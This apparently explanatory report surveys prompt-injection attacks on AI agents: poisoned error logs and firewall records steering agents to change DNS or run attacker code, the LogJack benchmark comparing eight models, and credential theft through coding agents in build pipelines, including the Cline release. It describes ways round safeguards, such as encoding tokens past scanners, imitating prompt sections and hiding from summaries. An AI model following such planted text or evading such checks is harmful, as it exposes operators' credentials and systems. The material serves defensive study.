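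Sentry has a reasonable case, because its service exists to store whatever a customer's software reports, and with a public key Sentry cannot tell a real crash from an invented one. Sternberg told TechSpective that he didn't dispute this, and added that Sentry cannot see what happens in a customer's agent after the data leaves its servers. Anthropic doesn't know enough about each customer's business to judge whether installing a particular program is normal. Sternberg compares this to the early years of cloud computing, when providers and customers took a long time to settle who was responsible for what.

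Sentry could still help by making it harder for text in a report to pass for Sentry's own advice. The agent would then receive accurate information about who wrote what, though the model might ignore it.

### Blocked requests and planted alerts

Tenet presented a second set of demonstrations at the DEF CON security conference in August 2026. One involved Cloudflare, which carries and screens traffic for a large share of the world's websites. Its firewall blocks suspicious requests and, in the configuration that Tenet examined, records them word for word. The researchers sent a request that the firewall blocked. An agent reviewing blocked requests read the recorded text, treated it as a real finding about the website and changed the site's DNS settings to fix the supposed problem. Those settings direct the site's visitors and mail, and the change would send both to an address that the attacker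 controlled. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, the agent reported the matter as resolved.

The firewall correctly refused the request, but its record of the refusal delivered the attack to the agent. No data had to leave the company during the attack. Whoever receives a company's mail also receives its password-reset messages, so a changed mail setting can lead to stolen credentials later.

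The researchers planted a false alert in Datadog, a service that monitors other companies' systems. To do this they used a type of key that belongs in the public part of a website, and they found more than 2,700 such keys on the internet. Claude Code read the alert while checking for errors, ran the attacker's program and exposed cloud credentials.

A third demonstration also used Sentry, which has its own AI agent, Seer, for analysing errors. Seer presented the attacker's remedy as its own finding, and a coding agent that consulted Seer then ran the program. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* names Cursor as an agent that trusted Seer's finding. An accurate source label would not have helped the coding agent much, because the remedy did come from Seer by then.

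Tenet reported that the Cloudflare attack worked 9 times out of 10 against Claude Code, which was running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, according to SC Media. If Tenet made exactly ten attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 55% to nearly 100%. The attack needed an agent with permission both to read the firewall's records and to change the site's settings. Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a set-up that might be susceptible, including six Fortune 500 companies. That is a small number given Cloudflare's reach, but it covers only the set-ups Tenet could find.

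Tenet reported its findings to all three vendors and said that everything fixable had been fixed before the talk. It also said the vendors accept that they cannot fix the underlying weakness from their side. Like the researchers who escaped Copilot's sandbox, Tenet found a way past the network restriction in Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app, and Anthropic patched the flaw.

### How Shah built LogJack

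Tenet's demonstrations show that these attacks can work. Unlike them, the LogJack test also allows a comparison of models and instructions. Harsh Shah, who works at Amazon but did this research independently, ran the test on 9 and 10 April 2026, two months before Tenet's first announcement.

LogJack consists of 42 pieces of log text, each stored in a real Amazon cloud account and surrounded by realistic material. They include application logs, error reports, output from software that builds and tests code, and records of activity on the account. Thirty-two contain an attack. In 26 of these, the planted command would grant extra permissions, take data, change settings or create new resources, and in the other six it would run an attacker's code. The remaining ten are harmless controls. Some of the controls describe incidents that somebody has already resolved and the steps they took, so that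 Shah could test whether a model would repeat the repairs.

The test agent had three tools for reading and two for running commands. The command tools accepted any command but recorded it instead of running it. A trial lasted up to eight exchanges and ended early if the model requested something dangerous. Shah gave each of eight models every item five times under each of three system prompts, for a total of 5,040 trials. Each model faced 160 attack trials and 50 control trials per prompt.

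Shah counted two kinds of failure. In the narrower kind, the first dangerous command the model requested matched the planted one word for word. The broader kind covered any dangerous command, including one the model composed itself. Software flagged commands as dangerous if they matched certain patterns, such as changes to permissions, access to credentials and destructive operations.

The results below are for the ordinary prompt, which told the model that it was a debugging assistant and could run commands to investigate and fix problems.

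| Model | Planted command run verbatim | Any dangerous command | Attacks noticed | Dangerous commands on harmless items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0 of 160 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 10 of 160 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 15 of 160 | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 14 of 160 | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 16 of 160 | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 34 of 160 | 0% |
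| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 128 of 160 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 115 of 160 | 0% |

The verbatim rate understates how much the planted text influenced several models. Kimi repeated the planted command in only 11.9% of trials but requested something dangerous in 42.5%, and it never requested anything dangerous on the harmless items. The planted text probably explains most of the difference between the two sets of items, but it may not explain all of it, because the sets also describe different faults.

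Llama requested dangerous commands on 44% of the harmless items, so part of its 99.4% reflects a general tendency to run commands it reads. Shah points out that such an agent is dangerous even without an attacker, and studies of over-helpful agents have examined that problem separately.

Devstral ran the planted command from one item in all five trials, and its explanation bears on Sternberg's theory. It gave as its reason that "The resolution is documented in the logs". Devstral attributed the fix to the log and treated the log as an authority, rather than mistaking the fix for its own idea.

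Shah gives a confidence interval for each verbatim rate, and Sonnet's runs from 0% to 2.3%. These intervals are probably too narrow as a guide to other logs, because they treat the 160 trials as independent. The trials are five runs of each of 32 items, all written by one person, and runs of the same item tend to come out alike. For example, GPT-4o refused one blatant item all five times and obeyed a more ordinary-looking one all five times.

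### Noticing an attack and resisting it

Sonnet detected 115 of the 160 attacks and never ran a planted command first, but it requested dangerous commands of its own in 31 trials. Shah concludes that detecting an attack and resisting it are separate abilities.

A planted log entry describes a fault and proposes a remedy. A model can reject the remedy as suspicious but still believe the fault is real, and then it will investigate or try to repair something an attacker invented. Shah describes Sonnet's 31 commands as investigation and repair influenced by the planted context. The pattern-matching may also have counted some reasonable steps as dangerous, since a careful investigation sometimes requires looking at credentials or permissions. Nobody checked the patterns against human judgement, but Sonnet triggered none of them in the 50 harmless trials, so false alarms are unlikely to explain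 all 31 commands.

Sonnet missed 45 attacks and did something dangerous in 31 trials, but Shah doesn't report how many trials were in both groups. All 31 could be among the 45, so the totals don't prove that Sonnet noticed an attack and then did something dangerous in the same trial. The same is true of Opus, which missed 32 attacks and requested dangerous commands in 25 trials.

Comparing the two Claude models gives better evidence. Opus noticed slightly more attacks than Sonnet did, yet it ran the planted command in 14 trials and Sonnet in none. Sonnet's safer result by this measure therefore didn't come from noticing more attacks. Opus also requested dangerous commands slightly more often on harmless items than on attack items, so the attacks seem to have changed which dangerous commands it ran rather than how often it ran them.

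In the clearest case, Gemini identified a command as suspicious and removed the part that would have sent data to an outside address, but ran the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system. A developer who tests only whether a model flags injected text would have recorded this as a success, even though Gemini did part of what the attacker asked.

Sonnet's 0% means only that the planted command was never the first dangerous command the model ran. Each trial stopped at the first dangerous command, so in those 31 trials Sonnet had no chance to go on and run the planted one. Shah had good reason to stop there, because the model's later behaviour would have depended on the test software's artificial reply.

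### What changed when the instructions changed

The second system prompt added a sentence telling the model to investigate and report but not to apply any fixes. The verbatim rate fell to 1.9% for Gemini, 0.6% for Opus and Qwen, and zero for every other model except Llama, which still ran the planted command in 30% of trials.

On the harmless items, Llama always followed the same instruction not to fix anything, and its rate of dangerous requests fell from 44% to zero. It failed to follow the instruction only when a log contained an attacker's text. The prohibition worked very well for the other models, but it still depended on the model following it. Removing the tools that run commands would have given the same result for Llama too.

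The success of Shah's report-only prompt is consistent with Tenet's finding that warnings failed, because the two instructions require different things of an agent. An agent that Tenet warned about untrusted data still had to recognise, when it acted, that a particular remedy came from an outsider. The report-only prompt removes the need for that judgement by forbidding the agent to run any remedy, whoever wrote it, but this also means the agent no longer repairs anything.

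The third prompt told the model that it must use its tools and should directly execute any fix it identified. Shah reports results only for the controls and for the six items that would run an attacker's code. Across the eight models, the planted code "ran" in 8 of 240 trials under the report-only prompt, 108 under the ordinary prompt and 114 under the third. Nearly all of the increase came from allowing the models to act rather than urging them to.

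The overall change was small, but individual models moved in both directions. GPT-4o rose from 22 of 30 trials to 28, Devstral from 15 to 19 and Kimi from 5 to 9, while both Claude models stayed at zero. Llama fell from 29 to 19, and its dangerous requests on harmless items also fell, from 44% to 28%.

Shah does not explain Llama's fall. The drop of ten trials could come from just two items on which Llama completely changed its behaviour, so it may depend on details of those items. But the parallel fall on the controls suggests that something about the third prompt made Llama less inclined to run what it read. If readiness to help were a single quality that made a model easier to hijack, an instruction to be more active should have made Llama easier to hijack, but it did the reverse. The result is small and comes from an old model, but it gives a reason not to explain these failures by eagerness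 alone.

### What the filters caught

Shah passed everything the agent read through an open-source classifier and filters from the three largest cloud companies. These tools recorded what they detected but blocked nothing, so they did not affect the models' results.

Microsoft's Prompt Shield flagged one of the 32 attack items, and Google's Model Armor flagged none. ProtectAI's open-source classifier also flagged one, and wrongly flagged a harmless item. Shah gave Amazon's filter no score because it did not inspect text returned by tools, which means it would not have protected a log-reading agent against this kind of attack.

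The filters did recognise the same planted instructions when Shah presented them outside the log. A vendor's published detection rate may therefore be a poor guide to how a filter will perform on the text a particular agent reads, and a company would do better to test the filter on its own logs. Error reports contain many suggested repairs, so a planted one blends in, as the EchoLeak requests did in office mail.

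Shah found that checking the agent's proposed commands worked better than checking what it read, because dangerous commands tend to contain recognisable elements. He calls this a partial success and gives no detection rate. When he reported the Model Armor result to Google, the company replied that its reward programme does not cover bypasses of its safety guardrails, however serious. He also filed a report with Microsoft.

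### One model, 0% and 90%

Shah and Tenet both tested Sonnet 4.6. The model never ran a planted command first in Shah's trials, but Tenet's Cloudflare attack worked on it about nine times in ten.

The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. Shah wrote one set of items and gave it to every model, while Tenet needed only one attack that worked and could discard the ones that failed. SecurityWeek reports that Tenet also had an AI agent devise an attack against another agent in a laboratory test, learning from each refusal, but it is unclear which of the demonstrations used the result. The software around the model also differed, as Claude Code supplies its own instructions and tools, while Shah used a bare test program. Finally, Tenet counted the takeover of a domain as a success, whereas Shah required a verbatim match.

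A low rate on a fixed set of attacks is therefore a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can achieve. It is still useful for comparing models, and the gap between Sonnet and Llama is far too large to come from the wording of the attacks. The ranking may be out of date, though, because GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 both came out in 2024 and were already old when Shah tested them. Wider tests have since measured newer models.

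Shah also did not test any commercial debugging agent. His test program let the model request any command, and he describes his results as an upper limit on the harm where a real agent has fewer powers. His main recommendation is therefore to restrict agents to reading logs, because an agent that can do nothing else cannot be made to change permissions or run code, whatever the logs contain. Where an agent must make changes, he recommends having a person confirm them and having software block the riskiest kinds.

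Tenet's free tool for Claude Code and Cursor takes a similar approach. It requires approval for every command, blocks outbound network connections by default and stops commands from reading credentials. Tenet, which sells software that monitors agents' behaviour, says these measures are not enough without such software, but it has published no comparison of the two.

Cloudflare uses AI agents to analyse security alerts for its customers. In the system Cloudflare (2026) described in October, conventional software gathers the evidence by fixed rules, and the agents pass recommendations to human analysts. A planted request could still produce a bad recommendation, and a hurried analyst might accept it. But a person would have to read the proposed DNS change before it could redirect anyone's mail.

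## Credential theft through coding agents in software build pipelines

Tenet's planted error reports reached coding agents that developers had started themselves. Companies also run coding agents inside build pipelines, the automated systems that test a program and release it to users. These agents may start automatically whenever a member of the public posts a comment or proposes a change to the code. Pipelines also hold the keys for publishing software, and an attacker who steals one can send malicious code to everyone who installs the program.

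### Why pipelines hold credentials

When a programmer submits a change, the pipeline fetches the new code, builds the program and runs the tests. For a release, it also uploads the finished program to where users download it. Many projects run their pipelines on GitHub Actions, a service from GitHub, the site where developers store and discuss code. Maintainers, the people who run a project, write a list of steps called a workflow and choose which events start it. GitHub carries out the steps on a temporary machine called a runner.

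Some steps need credentials. For example, only someone with permission can publish a new version of a package to npm, the public registry from which developers install packages of JavaScript code. Workflows can run when nobody is available to enter a password, so maintainers store a token with GitHub, which passes it to the job. The token often arrives as an environment variable, a named value that programs in the job can read. An agent also needs a key to use the model, which is billed to the maintainers, and usually a GitHub token to post its answer.

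Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue on a public project to report a bug or request a feature, or open a pull request to propose a change to the code. Answering these takes maintainers a lot of time, so some have an agent sort the issues or review the changes first. To do this, the agent has to read text written by strangers.

A single job can then meet all three of Willison's conditions for data theft. It has access to private data (the keys), it reads untrusted text (the issue or pull request), and it can send data out through the agent's reply, which GitHub shows to everyone.

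### Three agents that gave up their keys

The security engineer Aonan Guan first found this problem in Claude Code Security Review, Anthropic's tool for checking proposed code changes for vulnerabilities. Working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, Guan then tried the same approach on Google's Gemini CLI Action and on GitHub's Copilot agent, a programming tool separate from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Guan (2026) reported in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, published on 15 April, that all three agents leaked credentials.

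| Agent | Outsider's text | Credentials exposed | Where they appeared | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | Anthropic key and GitHub token | The agent's published review, and the job's log | $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | Title and comments of an issue | Gemini key | A public comment on the issue | $1,337 |
| GitHub Copilot agent | Hidden part of an issue | Four GitHub and Copilot credentials | A file in a pull request that the agent opened | $500 |

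Anthropic's code review tool pasted the title of a pull request into Claude's prompt. It did not limit which tools Claude could use, and the process that ran Claude inherited every environment variable in the job. The planted title contained instructions to run commands that displayed those variables and to report the output as a security finding. The attack depended on Claude being able to run commands, though a code reviewer only needs to read code and write comments.

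The researchers got past the safety instructions in the Gemini agent's prompt with text that followed the genuine material and imitated a trusted section of the prompt. This is the role confusion that Ye and colleagues studied.

GitHub had added three protections in ordinary software around its Copilot agent, and Guan got past all of them. The first removed sensitive variables from the process in which the agent ran commands, but other processes on the same machine still held them, and the agent's commands could read them there. The second scanned the agent's work for GitHub tokens before publishing it, but recognized only their usual form and missed tokens the agent had encoded differently. The third was a firewall that allowed connections only to approved addresses. These included GitHub, where the agent had to deliver its code, and the agent sent the stolen credentials there with the code.

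These fixed rules, like the link removal and image list in EchoLeak, had gaps that didn't depend on the model. The first gap is the most serious because an agent can't leak a key that isn't on its machine.

The attacks on Anthropic's and Google's tools needed no action by a victim, because opening a pull request or an issue can start the workflow. The attack on Copilot needed a maintainer to assign the issue to the agent. The agent receives text that the issue's author has marked as a hidden comment, but GitHub's page does not display it, so the maintainer would have seen only a harmless request.

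Guan demonstrated that each attack worked but gives no attack success rate. He notes that GitHub Actions by default withholds a project's secrets from pull requests that come from an outsider's copy of the code, so attacks through those pull requests work only where maintainers have overridden the default. The default does not cover issues. Some maintainers have overridden it, but Guan doesn't estimate how many.

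### Bounties without advisories

Guan reported the Claude flaw in October 2025. Anthropic asked whether the technique could also steal credentials, and he showed that it could (Lyons, 2026, *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*). In November, Anthropic raised its severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid him $100. The company told him that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", and added advice to its documentation to use the tool only on trusted pull requests.

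Anthropic also blocked the one command that Guan had used to read the credentials, but Guan points out that other commands can do the same thing. He predicts that a modified attack would still work, though he says in an update to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* that he did not attempt a full bypass of the repaired version. Google added more protective instructions to Gemini's prompt and left the agent's tools unchanged. Neither company limited its agent to the tools that its task required.

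GitHub first closed the report, calling the matter a known issue and saying it could not reproduce it. Guan replied with evidence from the agent's code that GitHub had built the software to prevent this kind of leak. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026. It described the exposure as an architectural limitation and said it was looking for ways to restrict the exposure.

None of the three vendors published an advisory or requested an entry in the CVE catalogue of software flaws, and none answered Lyons's questions. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* also criticises the vendors' silence. Guan told Lyons that he knew of users whose workflows were locked to a vulnerable version, and that without an advisory they might never learn that they were vulnerable or under attack. An attacker can also remove the visible traces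 from a pull request after an attack.

This matters more for pipeline tools than it did for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Microsoft could patch for every customer at once. A workflow runs whichever version of a tool its maintainers chose, and careful maintainers often pin that version so that a malicious update cannot reach them. They will keep a vulnerable version until they learn that they need to change it. GitHub can repair its Copilot agent for everyone because the agent runs on GitHub's infrastructure, but maintainers still needed a notice so that they would know to check old issues for hidden text, as Guan recommends.

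Users could have acted on CVE entries for the specific defects in Anthropic's and Google's tools, such as giving an agent commands it didn't need. Microsoft had already given EchoLeak an entry, and Anthropic gave one to a related flaw in Claude Code later in 2026. The vendors could have argued that CVE entries suit flaws that a new version removes, and that a new version doesn't remove prompt injection. An entry that listed a "fixed" version might also have made users feel safer than they were.

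### The unauthorised Cline release

Cline is an open-source AI programming tool whose makers had announced five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to answer new GitHub issues. They let anyone with a GitHub account trigger the agent and gave it permission to run commands.

The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the danger within days and reported it on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private channel and by e-mail. Over the next five weeks he followed up with a developer, the chief executive and the security address, and received a ticket number. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) made the flaw public on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within half an hour.

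Khan had tested the first step on a copy of Cline's project, using his own key. Issue titles went directly into Claude's prompt, so an attacker could write a title that made Claude install the attacker's package. Claude did so in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many he made. The package could run a program during installation, before Claude could inspect it. Since installing packages is also routine for a coding agent, Claude would have had to refuse because of who was asking.

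That gave the attacker control of the job that handled issues, which was of little use by itself. The job's GitHub token could read the project and write to issues but not change code, and the only other secret the attacker could reach directly was Cline's Anthropic key. The publishing tokens belonged to a separate workflow that released a test version of Cline every night.

The two workflows shared a cache, where GitHub stores files so that jobs needn't download them each time. A program running in the issue-handling job could replace cached files that the nightly release job would later load. The nightly job would then run the attacker's code with access to the publishing tokens. In November 2025, GitHub changed how it clears a full cache, and Khan writes that this made such replacements much quicker.

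Cline's tokens for publishing nightly test versions gave the same access as its tokens for regular releases. On the two marketplaces that distribute Cline's extension for code editors, a token covers everything from one publisher. On npm, a token can be limited to a single package, but Cline released its nightly and regular command-line versions as the same package.

Khan found signs that somebody had already used this route. Several nightly releases had failed between 31 January and 3 February in an unusual way that matched the traces left by a tool he had published for research on cache attacks. On 10 February an anonymous correspondent told him they held working Cline credentials, and he passed this on to Cline. Cline replied the next day that it had replaced all its publishing tokens and that the old ones no longer worked.

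Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that its staff had deleted the wrong npm token. They checked their work on a management page that showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program.

The only change in the new version was an added instruction that installed OpenClaw, the assistant whose logs Eye Security had tested. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the right token. In that time the package had over 4,000 downloads, according to ThreatCluster's *Cline CLI npm Package Compromised, Installs OpenClaw on Developer Machines* (2026). Probably fewer people were affected, because automated systems also download packages. Cline's editor extensions, which had been the main concern, were not affected.

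Cline describes the effect as low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and the attacker took no user data. That is a fair description of what happened, but the attacker could have used the same token to publish a program that stole passwords from each machine that installed it.

Unlike the vendors in Guan's study, Cline issued an advisory. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a record in a public database of flaws in open-source software, lists the affected and corrected versions, so users can check their own copies.

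### How much of it the injection caused

Nobody has publicly proved how the thief got the token. Khan calls the issue-handling agent the most obvious route but says the first step is unclear. An independent investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concludes that the attacker found Khan's public test before Khan announced the flaw, then injected instructions into Cline's agent. If so, the case also shows a risk of testing a flaw in public while the vendor ignores the private report.

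On that account, the injection let a stranger run programs in one job with few rights of its own. Ordinary pipeline errors did the rest:

- Cline let a job that strangers could influence share a cache with one that held publishing tokens.
- It used tokens for test releases that could also publish real ones.
- It left Khan's report unanswered for 39 days. The suspicious failures began on the thirtieth, so a prompt reply would probably have prevented the theft.
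- It deleted the wrong token. Without that mistake the thief could not have published anything on 17 February, whatever they had stolen.

Security specialists knew about all of these weaknesses before anyone put a language model in a pipeline, as Khan says. Khan argues that the agent added an easy way in. In this case an attacker only needed to open an issue, whereas previously they would have needed to get code into the project, take over a maintainer's account or find a weakness in how the pipeline handled proposed changes.

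Cline accepts this too. Its post-mortem compares an agent that reads untrusted input and can run commands to "giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on Cline's machine. The comparison is useful because it does not depend on the model's judgement. A maintainer who would not let strangers run commands in the pipeline also has no reason to let them ask Claude to run commands there.

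Cline removed the agent, and any replacement will have read-only access and won't be able to run commands. Workflows that handle publishing credentials no longer use the cache. Cline also stopped keeping a long-lived npm token that could be stolen. Instead, GitHub Actions now gives npm proof that a release comes from Cline's own workflow. When staff replace a credential, they must now test that the old one has stopped working.

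The last two repairs would have prevented the unauthorised release even if Cline had kept its agent. Removing the agent alone blocks the easiest method of attack but leaves the publishing tokens exposed to anyone who finds another.

### A reviewer's permissions in Azure DevOps

In the GitHub cases, the stolen credentials belonged to the project. An agent can also do damage with the permissions of the person who runs it, as Manifold Security showed in July 2026 with Azure DevOps, Microsoft's system for managing code and releases.

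Microsoft supplies a connector that lets agents use Azure DevOps through the Model Context Protocol. When a developer asks an agent to review a pull request, it has that developer's access rights. Secure.com's *Invisible Ink* (2026) describes how Francisco Rosales, a researcher at Manifold, hid instructions in a pull request's description, where the web page did not display them. The agent followed them and started a release pipeline in a different project, opened a confidential page, and posted its contents as a comment on the attacker's pull request. The hidden text also included an instruction to leave these actions out of the agent's summary. The attack worked on Claude Code and GitHub's command-line version of Copilot.

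The attacker had no rights in the second project. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, likewise says that the developer's permissions gave the agent access to sensitive data. Reviewers tend to be senior staff who work on several projects, so anyone who submits a change for review may gain access to far more than their own permissions allow.

Microsoft's connector marks outsiders' text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions, a technique called spotlighting. It marked pipeline output and internal pages but not pull request descriptions. Marking those too would help, but the model could still follow instructions in the marked text. A token limited to the project under review would have kept the agent out of the other project even if the agent had followed every injected instruction.

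When Manifold published, Microsoft had acknowledged the report but had not released a fix or a CVE entry. Secure.com's article ends by recommending software the company sells to monitor what agents do. The article also gives simpler advice that doesn't require such a product: limiting what the agent's token can access and removing tools that a review doesn't need.

### Configuration errors and unsafe defaults

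Anthropic's documentation places much of the responsibility on whoever sets up a workflow. It recommends that maintainers require approval before any outside contributor's change can start the agent. On this view, a project that exposes its keys did not follow the documentation's advice.

Cline's case supports that argument well. Claude's GitHub tool has a setting that lets people without write access to the project trigger the agent, and Cline's maintainers set it to allow everyone. They also chose the list of tools that let the agent run commands. According to Khan, the security firm Aikido had already publicly described this exact mistake. A vendor can't stop customers from combining permissive settings, but it could refuse to start an agent that has both a public trigger and the ability to run commands.

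The argument works less well for the tools in Guan's study. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review inherited every environment variable automatically, without the maintainer who installed it choosing that. The advice to review only trusted changes also makes the tool much less useful to open-source projects, which have the most reason to inspect code from strangers. The tool remains useful to a company whose staff write all the code, since most vulnerabilities are honest mistakes.

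The Copilot leak is even harder to blame on the customer. The maintainer assigned an issue to an agent built to work on issues. GitHub itself described the leak as an architectural limitation, and so attributed it to its own product.

The strongest evidence about default configurations comes from attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex that Elad Meged of the security firm Novee presented at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. Witts (2026) reports in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that Meged had stolen secrets from the vendors' own projects while those projects ran the default configurations. If the companies that built the agents did not configure them safely, they can hardly expect a small open-source team to do so.

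*Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes attacks that needed only a single GitHub issue to begin. The Claude Code attack let an outsider run programs and take GitHub and Anthropic credentials. The Gemini attack bypassed restrictions on which commands the agent could run. In OpenAI's workflow, one stage of the job could rewrite a file that a later stage would read as guidance, so planted instructions could survive between stages. Novee, which found the flaws, sells security services and had reason to present them as a general failure, and its results don't show how many other projects were exposed. But the vendors' responses confirm that the flaws were serious.

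Anthropic issued several patches and this time assigned a CVE entry. OpenAI separated the stages of its own workflow and documented the file as untrusted. This protects OpenAI, but customers with similar workflows have to make the change themselves. Google gave its flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and changed what Gemini CLI trusts when it runs unattended, although the change would break some customers' existing workflows.

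Google's change is the most persuasive concession to the critics, because a company has little reason to disrupt its customers over a mistake that only a few of them made. Starting with the narrow setting would have caused less disruption. Guan recommends that an agent begin with only the tools and secrets on a short list for its task. Maintainers who wanted an agent to run commands could still knowingly add that permission.

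## Injection attempts found in live web pages and phishing mail

Researchers staged nearly all the attacks described so far. The unauthorised Cline release was a real theft, but nobody has publicly proved that an injection caused it, and no real attack through the Copilot flaws is known. Several organisations have searched live web pages, mail and prompts for injected instructions and found thousands. Most came from website owners who wanted to disrupt, deter or influence AI programs, and very few tried to steal anything.

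### Attempts, hijacks and thefts

An attempt is text containing instructions that an outsider has put where an agent may read it. It becomes a hijack if an agent follows the instructions, and a theft if private data then reaches the outsider. Many attempts never get that far, perhaps because no agent visits the page or the model ignores the instructions. A hijacked agent may also be blocked from sending data out, as Copilot was in EchoLeak until the researchers found a route through Teams.

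Attempts, hijacks and thefts are also visible to different people. Anyone who can read the page or the mail can count attempts. Counting hijacks requires a record of what the agent did afterwards, which usually only its operator or vendor has. Counting thefts requires somebody to see the data leave or catch the thief using it.

### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

The most detailed public count of injection attempts covers web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. That half contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They added results from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan machines connected to the internet.

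The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injected instructions, which they had collected from earlier research and demonstrations and then varied. They found 31,206 matches. Many were on pages that only discuss prompt injection, such as tutorials and news articles, so two reviewers grouped the matches and checked whether the text was addressed to an AI program. They accepted every match in an HTTP header, a part of a server's reply that browsers don't display, because they reasoned that such phrases have no ordinary use there.

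This left 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. Only the Common Crawl results show how often they occur, because the researchers searched the other two services specifically for matches. In Common Crawl, they confirmed instructions on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, or about eight in every million pages.

The instructions had these aims, with some counted under more than one:

| Aim | Instructions | Hosts |
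|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI program or corrupt its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Restrict reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Make an AI visitor reveal itself | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract hidden information | 13 | 10 |

The most common template is a request for random numbers. At most 170 of the 15,387 instructions, or about 1%, would directly harm the owner of a working agent if carried out, and only if the agent had the access to do so. These comprise the 13 in the last row, of which nine were requests for the system prompt and four for secrets, and 157 counted under disruption, which contained commands of the kind that delete files or database tables.

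In the Common Crawl data, site operators wrote about 81% of the instructions on their own sites, and commenters wrote under 2%. Most of these writers are not attackers in the usual sense. An operator who doesn't want AI companies to collect the site's text may try to spoil what they collect. Others set traps. Nearly 600 instructions were meant to make an AI visitor reveal itself, for example by contacting an outside address. A data thief also needs an agent to contact an outside address, but here the request would reveal only that the visitor was a machine.

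Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions worked. They took 100 of them, each from a different page, and gave 13 models each page in four formats to summarise. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models given plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the markup that would show that a passage was hidden, so the passage looks like part of the article.

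The 1.6% figure understates the danger in some ways. The model produced an error in about an eighth of the trials, often because the page was too long. Other trials may have failed because the input format left out the part of the page that held the instruction. However, the models had no tools, so a successful injection could only spoil a summary. The researchers say they did not measure whether the influence would carry over into an agent's later actions. The study covers injection attempts on the live web and a mild form of hijacking in the laboratory, but has no data on thefts.

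A search for known phrases also finds careless attackers more easily than careful ones. A page worded like the EchoLeak mail would probably have matched nothing on the list. The researchers note that a hostile site could show its instructions only to AI agents and serve a harmless page to Common Crawl. Their method also misses text inside images, text in most other languages, and anything behind a login. They call their count a lower bound, and it probably undercounts skilled thieves the most.

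### Google's scans and Unit 42's detections

Google ran a similar search on several monthly releases of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages. Software looked for common injection phrases, Google's Gemini model classified whether each passage belonged naturally on its page, and people reviewed the results. Most of the initial matches were again educational. The rest were mainly pranks, attempts to win better treatment in AI search results, guidance for AI summaries, and efforts to keep AI programs away, including one site that tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading.

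Google found a small number of theft attempts, and the one example it shows was a website author's experiment. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. A few other pages tried to make an assistant delete the user's files, but Google thought these attempts were unlikely to succeed.

Between November 2025 and February 2026, detections in Google's malicious category rose by 32%. Google takes this as a sign of growing interest, but it gives no starting number, so the rise could represent a few dozen pages or thousands. It also does not say whether it adjusted for the varying size of the archive. The direction is informative because Google applied the same method each time, but two dates are weak evidence of a trend.

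In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents*, which describes malicious sites that tried to trigger payments, destroy data or extract sensitive information. One page advertised supposed military glasses and contained hidden text instructing an AI reviewer to approve the advert. Unit 42 concludes that criminals are using the technique.

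Unit 42 rated the severity of each attempt by what the attacker wanted, because defenders have little information about which attempts succeed. It rates a page "critical" if the page contains instructions to destroy a database, whether or not any agent would obey them. Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed success against an advert-checking system in real use. Its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells products that detect such pages.

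### Phishing mail with two readers

Phishing mail tries to trick a person into giving up a password or running malware. On 7 October 2026 the mail-security firm Barracuda described a campaign whose messages also addressed the recipient's AI assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the sample message looked like ordinary internal correspondence. Its sender and recipient addresses were the same, and it came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge mail by the sender's reputation.

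The recipient saw a password-protected attachment, with the password in the message. Encryption makes an attachment hard for security software to inspect, and opening this one would have led to stolen credentials or malware. The hidden text could make an assistant describe the mail as genuine or urgent when it summarised the inbox, and a recipient who had ignored the message might then go back to it.

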